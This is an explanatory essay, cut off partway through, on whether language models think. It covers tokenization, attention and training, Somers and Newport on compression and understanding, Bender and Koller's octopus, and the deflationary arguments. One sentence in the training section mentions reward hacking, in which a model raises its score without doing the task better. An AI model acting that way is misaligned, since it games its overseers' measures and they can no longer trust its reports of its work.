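# Do language models think? One type of thinking and the full range of human cognition

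## How language models work and what "thinking" can mean

A language model is a neural network trained on text that outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People disagree about whether these systems think. Some say they do not think at all, and others say they already think much as people do. An intermediate view is that they do one real type of thinking, the processing and understanding of language, but not most of what else a human mind does. Much of the disagreement depends on how the models work and which of several activities the word "thinking" refers to.

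### One prompt, token by token

*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) gives the example of a model answering the question "What is the connection between machine learning and epistemology?" The model has written part of its answer, up to "the process of knowledge", and now has to produce the next token. In the example, that token is "acquisition", followed by a comma and then "justification".

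Before the network processes text, a small program cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model whose design is public, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and "induction" is number 14355. Some current models have vocabularies of more than 200,000. These numbers carry no information about meaning, so the network looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2 and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3). Training gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar surroundings, such as "buy" and "purchase". The network also adds a vector for each token's position, since word order matters.

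So far, the vector for "knowledge" is the same in any text. Attention adjusts it to this one. The network multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of "knowledge" with the key of every token up to that point by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. It converts the results into shares that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The result is a new vector for "knowledge" that includes information from relevant earlier tokens, however far back they are. The largest GPT-2 runs 25 of these comparisons in parallel, passes the results through a conventional network layer, and goes through this whole block 48 times. Nobody writes grammar or facts into the model. Any that it has are in its weights, the numbers that determine how the network computes. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

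At the end the network gives every token *i* in the vocabulary a score *z*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is a setting called the "temperature", and lowering it favors higher-scoring tokens more strongly. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. The program draws one token according to these probabilities (Pietsch notes that always taking the most probable one makes the text duller), adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

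A forward pass is one run through the network. The context window is the text the model can take into account, including what it has just written. It holds up to 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 and over 100,000 in more recent models. Ordinary use does not change the weights.

### Where the weights come from

Training starts with next-token prediction. The developers show the model a stretch of real text, hide the next token, and compare the model's probabilities with the actual token. The penalty, or loss, is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the right token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. An optimization procedure then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips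 for weeks or months.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, explained on WBUR's *Brainwaves* that after "this morning for breakfast, I ate", a bowl of oatmeal is probable and a pile of children's blocks is not. To get this right, a model must encode in its weights something about breakfasts, or at least about how people write about them. Much of the dispute over whether models think is about whether the difference between those two matters.

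After this stage, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, and then on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second network scores highly. People may do little of the comparing themselves. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company built the helpfulness score for its R1 model from 66,000 pairs of answers, with an earlier DeepSeek model judging which answer was better.

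For some tasks no judge of taste is necessary, because a program can check the result. Mathematics problems have known answers, and code either passes its tests or fails them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to the "reasoning" models of 2024 to 2026, beginning with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's version shows the mechanics. For each question the model writes 16 answers, a program gives each a reward *r*, and each answer then receives a score relative to its group:

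$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less so, without grading the steps in between. During this training, an experimental model called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 edition of a US school mathematics competition. Its answers also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, with passages in which it rechecked earlier steps or tried another approach, though the developers had given it no examples of either.

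*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents checkable rewards as an improvement that dispenses with human feedback, which is true of R1-Zero but not of the finished R1. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek combined checkable rewards with example conversations and preference scores. It used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better.

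A model that has gone through all this is still a "next-token predictor" in the form of its output, because each forward pass still ends in a probability for every token. But what the probability represents has changed. During the first stage, there is a real next token, and the probability is a forecast of it. During reward training, there is no existing text to forecast. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) formally treats the text so far as a state, the selection of a token as an action, and the model as a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A high probability now partly reflects that choosing such tokens led to reward. It still partly reflects prediction, because reward training starts from weights that prediction produced, and DeepSeek's objective includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.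 Models trained on human preferences do get somewhat worse at predicting arbitrary text, as one would expect if their probabilities are no longer purely forecasts. Mitchell told WBUR that the later training is also simple next-word prediction, which fits the training on sample conversations but leaves out the rewards. The familiar objection that a model is "just" predicting the next token is ambiguous in the same way, since it could refer to the form of the output or to what the probabilities represent.

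### Three things people call "the model"

Sometimes "the model" means a single forward pass. The network has a fixed number of layers, so a hard question gets roughly as much computation per token as an easy one. *ThinkSum* (Whitammer and Jojic, 2022) called this "fast associative thinking" and said that the process creates and retains no intermediate information apart from the token produced. This is a little too strong, because attention gives later passes access to the vectors computed for earlier tokens, and a partial result can persist in those vectors without appearing as a word. But the vectors depend entirely on the text so far, and nothing else carries over between passes.

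More often people mean a model that writes a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer. Each written token goes back into the context window, where later passes can build on it, so the model can use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. The *International AI Safety Report* prints two replies to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and forced each line to fit. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejected the pencil and candle because being up high or drowned has little to do with how they are made or used, and chose the coffee bean. One riddle is weak evidence, but a theoretical result also suggests that writing out intermediate steps can help. *How reinforcement learning after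 next-token prediction facilitates learning* analyzes a task in which a model must say whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When worked-out solutions are rare in the training text, a model trained only to predict the next token needs extreme amounts of data or computation to learn the task. Reinforcement learning afterwards enables the model to learn it, partly by making its responses longer.

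In its prompt for R1-Zero, DeepSeek wrote that the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind", and it used a format reward to encourage the model to put its reasoning between tags containing the word "think". The word "think" in a transcript is therefore a label the engineers chose, and it doesn't show whether the text under it is thinking.

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, and often with stored notes, so that it can act over many steps. The surrounding software passes the model's output to a web browser or a code interpreter, puts the result back into the context window and runs the model again. In Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?*, Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist at Brown University, described a user who plans her daughter's birthday party with a chatbot and finds the next day that the system still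 has the names and the budget. The model's weights have not changed. The details are stored as notes in a separate file, and deleting that file leaves the same model everyone else uses. Retraining the weights on the day's news would be far harder to undo. Pavlick is willing to call both processes learning, but thinks they are very different kinds.

Many arguments about language models go wrong by confusing these units. The claim that a model cannot go back and correct itself is true of a forward pass but false of a chain of thought. The claim that it forgets everything when the conversation ends can be true of a bare model but false of an agent with a notes file. A defender of the sweeping claim may reply that the file is no more part of the thinker than a diary is. That reply is worth considering, but it is about where to draw the boundary of the system rather than what the system can do.

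Philosophers also ask which individual would be doing the thinking, if any is. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the candidates David Chalmers distinguishes, including the model itself, a particular piece of hardware running it, and the "virtual instance". A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of the hardware. Chalmers prefers the "thread", a chain of virtual instances that continue the same conversation in turn, because a product may switch models partway through. *Where is the Mind?* defends the virtual instance even when the model changes. We can ask what a forward pass or an agent can do without settling this question.

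### What people mean by "thinking"

When WBUR asked Mitchell to define thinking, she first said that it is not really a scientific term. Its meaning has also changed over time, often because of AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers tended to picture thought as a series of conscious logical steps, and the programs they wrote to follow such steps worked poorly on real problems. Pavlick expects scientists to break concepts like "thinking" and "understanding" into smaller ones that they can define precisely. She resists answering yes or no to whether models think because, in her view, they already meet some aspects of what people mean by the word.

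"Thinking" can refer to at least five activities. One is grasping a situation. Someone who hears "the bank turned her down, so she asked her brother" understands that she needed money without having to work it out. Another is reasoning step by step, where one thought supports the next, as when a person concludes from last night's rain that the ground is wet. A third is the conscious inner monologue, the voice many people notice in their heads. A fourth is planning, which means choosing present steps by representing later ones or a goal. The longest is directed inquiry, in which a person keeps a question in mind, notices what is missing, looks for it, and doesn't settle for a poor answer.

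In people, these kinds of thinking usually occur together, which may be why we use one word for all of them. But they can also occur separately. Most listeners grasp most sentences without any commentary in their heads, and a driver can plan a route without putting it into words. In language models, they may be even more separate, divided among the three units. If grasping occurs at all, it could occur within a forward pass. Extended step-by-step reasoning is easiest to look for in a chain of thought, and an inquiry that lasts for days needs something like an agent. A chain of thought reads like an inner monologue, but this similarity in wording does not show that any experience accompanies it.

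Most parties to the debate do not treat consciousness as a condition for thinking. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) take thinking to be movement between thoughts, including beliefs and desires, and assume that all of it can be nonconscious. This allows ordinary evidence to bear on whether language models think. Pavlick suspects that part of what people mean by "really understand" may simply be "is human", and under that meaning no experiment could show that a machine really understands.

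Alan Turing made the best-known attempt to avoid defining "thinking." In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the British mathematician proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of conversation. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The measure is how often the machine escapes detection. The test combines every sense of "thinking" into a single verdict, based only on the machine's output. Gottlieb and colleagues call this general approach a black-box strategy and contrast it with research into what happens between input and output. A system might keep up a conversation by understanding what people say, yet be unable to plan or to learn anything lasting. Turing's test was not designed to distinguish that system from one that can do all of these.

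There are four competing positions on whether language models think. The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that they do not think at all. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that if the models think, they probably do so only by association, moving between thoughts because the thoughts are linked rather than because one supports another. The one-type view is that the models do one real type of thinking, language processing and understanding, but lack other main parts of human cognition. The writer James Somers and the computer scientist Cal Newport debate this view in an essay and a response. The most generous view is that the models already think in a general way, with gaps that are matters of degree.

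## The view that language models do one type of thinking

In November 2025, Somers (2025) argued in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, an essay for The New Yorker, that ChatGPT has no inner life yet seems to know what it is talking about. Newport replied that month in a blog post, *When it Comes to AI*. He accepted that language models contain a good deal of understanding and listed what he thinks they lack.

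Somers is a programmer as well as a writer, and he discloses that his employer, a trading firm, has invested in AI companies, including Anthropic. He used to believe that the models only shuffle words around, but changed his mind after using them at work, where they took in the details of thousands of lines of code in seconds and found subtle bugs. His main example is about a friend, Max, who had to turn on a playground sprinkler and found a shed full of old pipes and valves. Max sent ChatGPT a photograph and a description of the problem. It replied that he was looking at a backflow preventer, typical of irrigation systems, and that the yellow ball valve near the bottom probably controlled the water. Max turned the valve and the sprinkler came on.

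The training data may well have included similar photographs and plumbing advice, so one success proves little. But the reply did depend on identifying what was in the picture and what Max wanted from it. Somers calls this understanding, or having a grasp of what's going on, and says people underrate it as a kind of thinking because it is mostly unconscious. He thinks the public argument keeps confusing it with having a stream of consciousness, which leads some people to say that ChatGPT obviously isn't thinking, and with solving logic puzzles, which leads others to say that it obviously is.

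### From prediction to thinking

Broken into steps, the argument of the essay goes like this:

1. A system that predicts text well has compressed it, meaning that it has captured regularities in the text instead of storing every case.
2. Compression of this kind is understanding.
3. Understanding is a kind of thinking.
4. Language models predict text very well.
5. So language models do one kind of thinking.

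Somers takes the link between compression and understanding from *What Is Thought?* (2003), a book by the machine-learning researcher Eric Baum. A simple example is a line of best fit through a plot of a thousand people's heights and shoe sizes. The line is defined by two numbers, yet it captures much of what the points have in common and predicts roughly where new ones will fall. On this account, the brain compresses experience in a similar way. A baby guesses where its falling food will go, and a wrong guess changes the connections between neurons. Over time these changes add up to a compressed model of the world.

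The link between prediction and compression is exact. Suppose two people have copies of the same language model, and one wants to send the other a text using as few bits (zeros and ones) as possible. Both can run the model on the text so far, so both have the same probabilities for the next token. They can therefore agree on short codes for probable tokens and long codes for improbable ones. Under the best such code, a token to which the model gave probability *p* costs

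$$-\log_2 p \ \text{bits}$$

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1/1024 takes 10 bits, because 1024 is 2 to the tenth power. Without prediction, encoding one of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary takes about 15.6 bits. If a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/1024, the phrase takes 14 bits instead of about 62. If a better model raises the last probability to 1/16, the phrase takes 8 bits.

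This cost is the training loss in different units, so next-token prediction trains a model to shorten the code for its training text.

But the calculation leaves out the size of the model. A large enough network could store all of its training text word for word and predict it perfectly, so that encoding each token would take almost no data. It would have compressed nothing, because the network would be as big as the text. Somers addresses this with the example of DeepSeek, whose downloadable model he says is one six-hundredth the size of the text it learned from. That is far too small to hold a copy of everything, although the model could still have memorized particular passages. The first premise therefore holds up well, but the second is much more open to dispute.

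### The JPEG and the calculator

In a 2023 New Yorker article, "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding fine detail. Somers takes Chiang to mean that the program is less impressive than it seems, because it takes in the internet and gives back an imperfect copy that is just fluent enough to pass for intelligent. On this view, compression loses information and has nothing to do with understanding.

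Chiang also observed that the best way to compress a text file containing millions of sums is to write a calculator program, and Somers uses this observation to support the opposite view. There are a million additions of two numbers from 0 to 999, and each answer fits in 11 bits, so a table of the answers takes up about 1.4 megabytes. A short program can produce all of them. For numbers of up to ten digits, the table would need 10<sup>20</sup> entries, while the program would hardly need to grow. The program also gives correct answers to sums that were never in the file, which a table can't do. Chiang concluded that "the greatest degree of compression can be achieved by understanding the text", and Somers suggests that language models may be starting to do this.

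There are two problems with this. First, predicting text well in general doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the rule in any particular case. Sums make up a small part of what people write, so a model can reach a low average loss while only approximating them. Newport recounted an example in a 2024 blog post. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, had given GPT-4 the equation 7×4 + 8×8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. The answer is to replace the 4 with a 6, but GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. This shows that a model can write fluently about arithmetic without being able to calculate reliably. One mistake by a model from 2023 doesn't show what current models can do, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero later solved most of a set of competition problems.

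Second, a calculator compresses sums perfectly, but hardly anyone would say that it understands arithmetic, or that a line of best fit understands feet. If compression were enough for understanding, both would have some. Baum's defenders could accept that they do and say that understanding comes in degrees, with the calculator near the bottom. Or they could say that "compression of this kind" means something broader, which captures many regularities and connects them. A calculator can add 7 and 5, but it can't tell that a question about two bags of apples calls for addition. The essay's other main idea is about that ability.

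### "Seeing as" and Kanerva's memory

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, holds that the essence of thinking is "seeing as", or recognizing a particular thing as a case of something more general. A reader sees a scrawl as the letter A, even in unfamiliar handwriting. A chess grandmaster sees a position as a probable draw. Someone in a meeting sees it as an emperor-has-no-clothes situation. The meeting looks nothing like the fairy tale, but they share a pattern of who knows something and who is willing to say it.

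Hofstadter thought that Pentti Kanerva, a Finnish American cognitive scientist, had found a mechanism that could do this. In *Sparse Distributed Memory* (1988), Kanerva treated thoughts, sensations and memories as points in a space with a very large number of dimensions. In a simple version, each point is a list of 1,000 zeros and ones, and the distance between two points is the number of places where the lists differ. The memory then works as follows:

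1. Two random lists differ in about 500 places, and almost never in fewer than 400. Unrelated memories therefore lie far apart.
2. Every list still has an enormous number of close neighbors. More than 10<sup>23</sup> lists differ from it in exactly ten places.
3. To store a memory, the system adds it to many storage locations whose addresses lie near the memory's own address.
4. To recall it, the system starts from a cue, such as the original list with 100 places wrong. The cue is 100 places away from the original and about 500 from anything unrelated.
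5. The system pools what it finds in the locations near the cue and takes the majority value at each place. If the memory isn't too full, the result is closer to the original than the cue was, and the system can use it as the next cue.

An incomplete or altered cue can bring back the right memory. The smell of hay can bring back a summer camp, and a new chess position can remind a player of similar old games. Somers argues that every kind of thinking, whether a daydream or a proof, depends on the relevant thing coming to mind at the right time.

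He then finds the same mechanism in language models. Their token vectors are also points in a space of many dimensions, where some analogies can be solved by arithmetic. In the standard example, the vector for "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" is closest to the vector for "Rome". Attention gives the most weight to the keys that most closely match a query, which also resembles Kanerva's recall procedure. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that the mathematics of the transformer, the network design that uses attention, closely approximates Kanerva's model.

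This convergence is suggestive, but it shows less than it may appear to. Attention retrieves from the text in the context window, whereas Kanerva was describing a memory for a lifetime of experience. If both systems retrieve by similarity, that explains how something comes to mind but leaves open whether anything understands it. Somers himself says the convergence may have moved him too easily.

Somers has better evidence from experiments inside the models. Anthropic's researchers identified groups of artificial neurons, which they call features, that become active for particular concepts. They turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, and when a user asked for a chocolate cake recipe, the suggested ingredients included a quarter cup of dry fog and a cup of warm seawater. Because turning up the feature changed the text, the feature must help to produce it. Somers notes that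 this research had not gone through peer review. The experiment is also evidence only that a model represents a concept, which is just part of understanding a situation. In the sprinkler case, the model had to apply several concepts to the right parts of one photograph.

Hofstadter's change of mind carries some weight because he had been a prominent critic. In 2018 he wrote that Google Translate and similar systems lacked understanding. GPT-4 changed his opinion in 2023. He told Somers that such systems do things very much like thinking, and that one could say they are thinking "just in a somewhat alien way". This didn't please him, and he said that the research confirmed many of his ideas but took away from the beauty of what humanity is. His reasons were mostly about what the systems can do, such as translating and making analogies. His change of mind therefore shows that they can do things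 a well-informed skeptic had expected them to fail at, but not that they do them by Kanerva's mechanism.

Even someone who grants that the models understand could reject the third premise. If all thinking depends on the relevant thing coming to mind, then understanding is necessary for thinking, but it could be necessary without being a kind of thinking, as a blood supply is. The chess example gives a reply. When a grandmaster sees that a bishop is weak, she has already done part of the work of assessing the position. A beginner would have to do that part by laborious calculation, if he could do it at all. It seems odd to call his calculation thinking and her recognition merely a precondition for it. I think this reply works for humans only if recognition affects what a person goes on to do, and the same condition should apply to a model.

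### The reservations in the essay

The last third of the essay is more cautious. Kenneth Norman, a neuroscientist at Princeton, worried that people had gone straight from strong skepticism to dropping their guard, and Somers admits to being one of them. Some of Somers's doubts are about the pace of progress. Three months after the release of GPT-5, he thought that larger models were bringing smaller gains. That judgment was about late 2025 and has little bearing on whether the models understand anything.

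His doubts about learning are more relevant here. By the estimates he cites, GPT-4 was trained on trillions of words, several hundred thousand times as many as the few million children need to become fluent. Babies seem to start with useful expectations, for instance that the world consists of objects and that other people have beliefs. They also run small experiments, and curiosity and frustration push them to try things just beyond their ability. A model does none of this once its training is finished. Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, also pointed out that saving notes about a user doesn't change a chatbot's network. A human brain keeps changing, and according to one theory it replays selected memories during sleep to train the neocortex.

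Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, thinks that ChatGPT "radically demystifies thinking", but she suspects that the models work because they are "piggybacking on language". This complicates the argument from compression. People have already divided the world into objects, causes and motives by the time they write about it, so writers have done some of the compression that a model appears to achieve. Somers reports that models did worse where they could rely less on language. Video models could show a glass bouncing when it should have shattered. Ida Momennejad, a cognitive neuroscientist at Microsoft Research, gave language models a virtual walk through a building and then asked about routes and shortcuts. They tended to fail or invent paths in all but the most basic layouts. She concluded that they don't really plan, although Somers also cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude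 seemed to pick a rhyme before writing the line.

### Newport's list of what is missing

Newport contrasts the essay with the biologist Bret Weinstein's remarks on Joe Rogan's podcast. Weinstein had compared a language model to a baby that runs little experiments to learn what to say to get what it wants, and he expected such a system to become conscious eventually. Newport replies that the same fixed network produces every word of a deployed model's answers. He says it can't experiment or want anything, doesn't plan or learn, and has "no spontaneous or ongoing computation, and no updatable model of its world". He infers that it certainly isn't conscious. But he agrees that fixed networks can encode an impressive amount of understanding and apply it when they produce text.

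His criticism of Weinstein is right about deployed models but less so about training, since reinforcement learning is a form of trial and error. That process ends when the developers stop training the model.

Newport also discussed the essay on his podcast, *Deep Questions*. According to Summify's *What the Internet Keeps Getting Wrong About AI*, a machine-made summary of the episode, he agreed that language models think in a specific sense but added that this is only one type of thinking, confined to producing language. The wording is the summary's and may not be his. According to the summary, he also compared language models to the brain's language center, which, if isolated, might still process language in sophisticated ways but would not be conscious or amount to a whole mind. Evelina Fedorenko, an MIT neuroscientist, uses language models to study language in the brain, and her work bears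 directly on this comparison.

Whatever Newport's exact words on the podcast, he had already written about several types of thinking. He ended the 2024 post by saying that what matters is how well people can combine "many different types of digital cognition". He had in mind systems that join a language model to separate planning programs. Summify reports that he described a similar combination on the podcast, with modules for understanding the world, values, memory and learning in real time.

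The weak step is inferring the rest of the list from "fixed". Fixed weights mean that the network itself learns nothing during use, but they don't imply that it can't plan, since a chess program can search through future moves without any change to its code. Nor do they rule out an updated picture of the situation, because the vectors inside the network change with every new piece of text. In 2024, Newport also argued that the models are "static and feedforward" and so cannot loop back or explore possibilities. That is true of a single forward pass, but a reader replied under the post that a model can write a plan and then follow it, since its output goes back into the input. Whether models actually do this is an empirical question.

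Newport has since stated one of his claims more strongly on the podcast Better Offline, where he said that a language model used as a planner makes no step-by-step evaluations, has no clearly isolated goal and "doesn't have a world model". The blog post had denied only that language models have a world model they can update. The difference is important because a language model could know a great deal about how the world works and still fail to keep track of what has just happened. The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with the definition of thinking Newport takes from Somers, which is using a compressed model of the world to make predictions.

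### Four claims to test

Newport's list becomes easier to test when each item specifies what would count against it:

1. **Planning:** a language model does not choose its present words or actions by representing later ones. It would count against this if researchers found a representation of a later word inside a model and could change the words leading up to it by altering that representation. A written plan would count only if it actually guided the steps that followed.
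2. **World model:** a language model does not keep a picture of the current situation that it updates as events unfold. Suppose a story puts some keys in a drawer and a character then moves them to a bowl. A model that tracks the situation should represent the new location and use it in later answers, including answers to questions that don't mention the move. General knowledge about where people keep keys would not be enough.
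3. **Drives:** a language model has no lasting internal state that makes it seek something without being asked. Evidence against this would be an aim that persists across unrelated tasks and affects what the model does when neither the user nor the developer's instructions call for it.
4. **Learning:** using a language model makes no lasting change to what it knows or can do. The test is to let it practice a task, clear the context window and see whether it has improved. With fixed weights and no stored notes it can't have, so the dispute is about agents that keep notes and systems whose developers let the weights change during use.

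## The case that they do not think, and the reply that they only associate

Somers and Newport both credit language models with some understanding. Other writers deny that the models think at all, on two main grounds. The first is that a system that only learns to continue text never connects words with the things they stand for. The second is that anything that thinks responds correctly to evidence at least some of the time, and a language model would not.

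### The octopus and the parrot

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it spots statistical patterns well and in time learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the octopus has seen many similar exchanges. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for an opinion, the octopus gets by with vague praise. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks what to do. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

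Bender and Koller define the form of a sentence as its marks or sounds, and its meaning as the relation between that form and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. The octopus had only form, as does a model trained only on text, so they concluded that such a model cannot learn meaning. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, connect this argument with an older puzzle called the grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese and looks up a word in an all-Chinese dictionary finds only more Chinese words.

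Bender and Koller sent the message about the bear to GPT-2, and its replies were useless. Current chatbots give usable advice, since people have written far more about bears than two islanders would. This doesn't refute the argument, because the model might only be passing on what people who knew about bears wrote. But the octopus's failure made its ignorance obvious, and without a similar failure, the case against the models depends on Bender and Koller's account of meaning.

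Millière and Buckner review two ways of rejecting that account. The first starts from the philosopher Saul Kripke's observation that a person can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he was a physicist, because a chain of speakers connects the person's use of the name to Feynman. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way, because the model got them from people whose words already refer. The second starts from words such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which have meaning although there is no object to point to. Piantadosi and Hill argue that such words get their meaning from their connections with other words, which a model can learn from text.

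Kripke's account normally requires a speaker to intend to use a name as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires intentions of this sort, and that a language model can't plausibly have them. Other philosophers think a model can borrow reference without any intention. Even if they are right, a model's words could refer without the model thinking, just as the names in a printed atlas refer to real cities though the atlas doesn't think. Whether a model thinks depends on whether its internal states represent things, which is a separate question from whether its sentences do.

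Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the skeptical view its best-known name in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021). They described a language model as a system that stitches words together according to probabilities "without any reference to meaning". Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, replies that at the lowest level a human brain only fires neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that this yields meaning. A description of a system's smallest operations therefore can't show whether meaning is present, and Rapaport himself finds it far from clear that the models understand language.

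Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, clarified a more limited warning he had given about words such as "believes". Suppose Alice asks Bob and a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer "Burundi". Bob knows that Alice is asking and what she wants to know, and he could look at a map or argue the point with her. The bare model behind the chatbot produces "Burundi" because that word is likely to come next, just as "little" is likely to come after "Twinkle, twinkle", and knowing which word is likely is different from knowing where a country is.

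Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and could never have beliefs. He says he didn't mean this, and that he should have written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it. He also points out that the bare model isn't really the interesting case, because people use larger systems built around it. A system that can look things up has some way to check its answer about Burundi.

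Research on models' internal activity also gives reason for caution. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a statement was true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training. They had apparently learned to detect something that often goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence. These methods failed to find beliefs, but other methods might still find them.

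### What "just predicting the next token" leaves open

Calling a model a parrot and calling it a next-token predictor are different claims. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that parrots mimic sounds and don't predict words. The word "parrot" implies that a system is insensitive to meaning, whereas "next-token predictor" names a task that might require sensitivity to meaning to do well.

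Millière and Buckner call the usual objection the "redescription fallacy". Critics note that developers trained the model to reduce its errors in predicting tokens, and infer that it only predicts tokens and so can't reason. They overlook the later training, which rewards other things, and they treat the training goal as a full description of the resulting system. A table that lists the word that most often follows each English word is a next-token predictor, and nobody thinks it reasons. A system that works through a sum to predict what comes after the equals sign is also a next-token predictor. Because the label fits both, we can't use it to determine which one a language model is more like.

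*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* makes a similar point by taking the reduction one step further, to the claim that the models only crunch numbers. Most people would find this description unhelpful because it leaves out what the numbers are for. A critic who says the models only predict the next token already accepts that a higher-level description can be correct, and needs a reason to reject all the others.

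Critics infer from a language model's simple training objective that the model itself is simple. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, apply the same reasoning to people. Evolution favors organisms that leave descendants, so humans would be "just next-child producers" and wouldn't really think. That conclusion is absurd, so the inference must be flawed. Hussain and colleagues concede that our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than online text and may have done more to encourage thinking. The analogy therefore shows that a simple objective can produce a thinker, but not that next-token prediction does. They suggest that it might, because people had aims when they wrote the training text, and a model that represents those aims should predict the text better.

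Hussain and colleagues also discuss the claim that a model is "just a machine". If only humans can think by definition, no discovery about machines could change the answer. Researchers learned a good deal about animals after they stopped treating some mental capacities as uniquely human. But Hussain and colleagues make no positive case that the models think. They also exempt Bender and Koller from their criticism, because those two specify what they think is missing. Bender and Koller's octopus argument therefore needs its own answer.

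Scott Alexander went further in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), which distinguishes several levels at which we can describe a mind. Evolution gave humans their learning algorithms, as AI companies give models theirs. In his account, the human algorithms mostly work by predicting the next sensation and correcting the errors, much as training makes a model predict the next token. Both kinds of learning produce internal procedures that need not involve thinking about prediction. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what her teacher will say after "three plus three is", but later she just adds the numbers.

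Alexander's example is a task that really is next-token prediction, in which Claude has to predict where a line of text will break. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helices. Nobody could have worked this out from the training task, so we have to look inside a model to learn how it does something.

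But counting characters is far from thinking, since a word processor can do it too. The experiment doesn't test Alexander's further conjecture that a model's higher-level procedures look like ordinary thinking. His comparison with people also depends on predictive coding, an influential but unsettled theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input. Alexander calls the match between predictive coding and token prediction close rather than exact. If predictive coding is wrong, his distinction between task and mechanism would still hold, but people and models would not be predictors in the same sense.

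A critic can accept the distinction and propose a mechanism that isn't thinking. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table of every possible exchange. Millière and Buckner note that language models don't work this way, since they produce text that was not in their training data. A more careful critic says that they interpolate, succeeding on problems close to familiar ones and failing on others. Researchers can test this by making small changes to well-known puzzles. Some models that could solve advanced mathematics problems failed on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

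Failures like this are stronger evidence about what a particular model can do reliably than evidence that it never thinks, since people also give a familiar answer when the question has changed. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two kinds of argument against the view that models think, one based on how their behavior arises and the other on how easily it breaks down. It finds neither decisive, largely because both tend to assume what the other side denies.

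### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, give an argument that they contrast with Bender and Koller's:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

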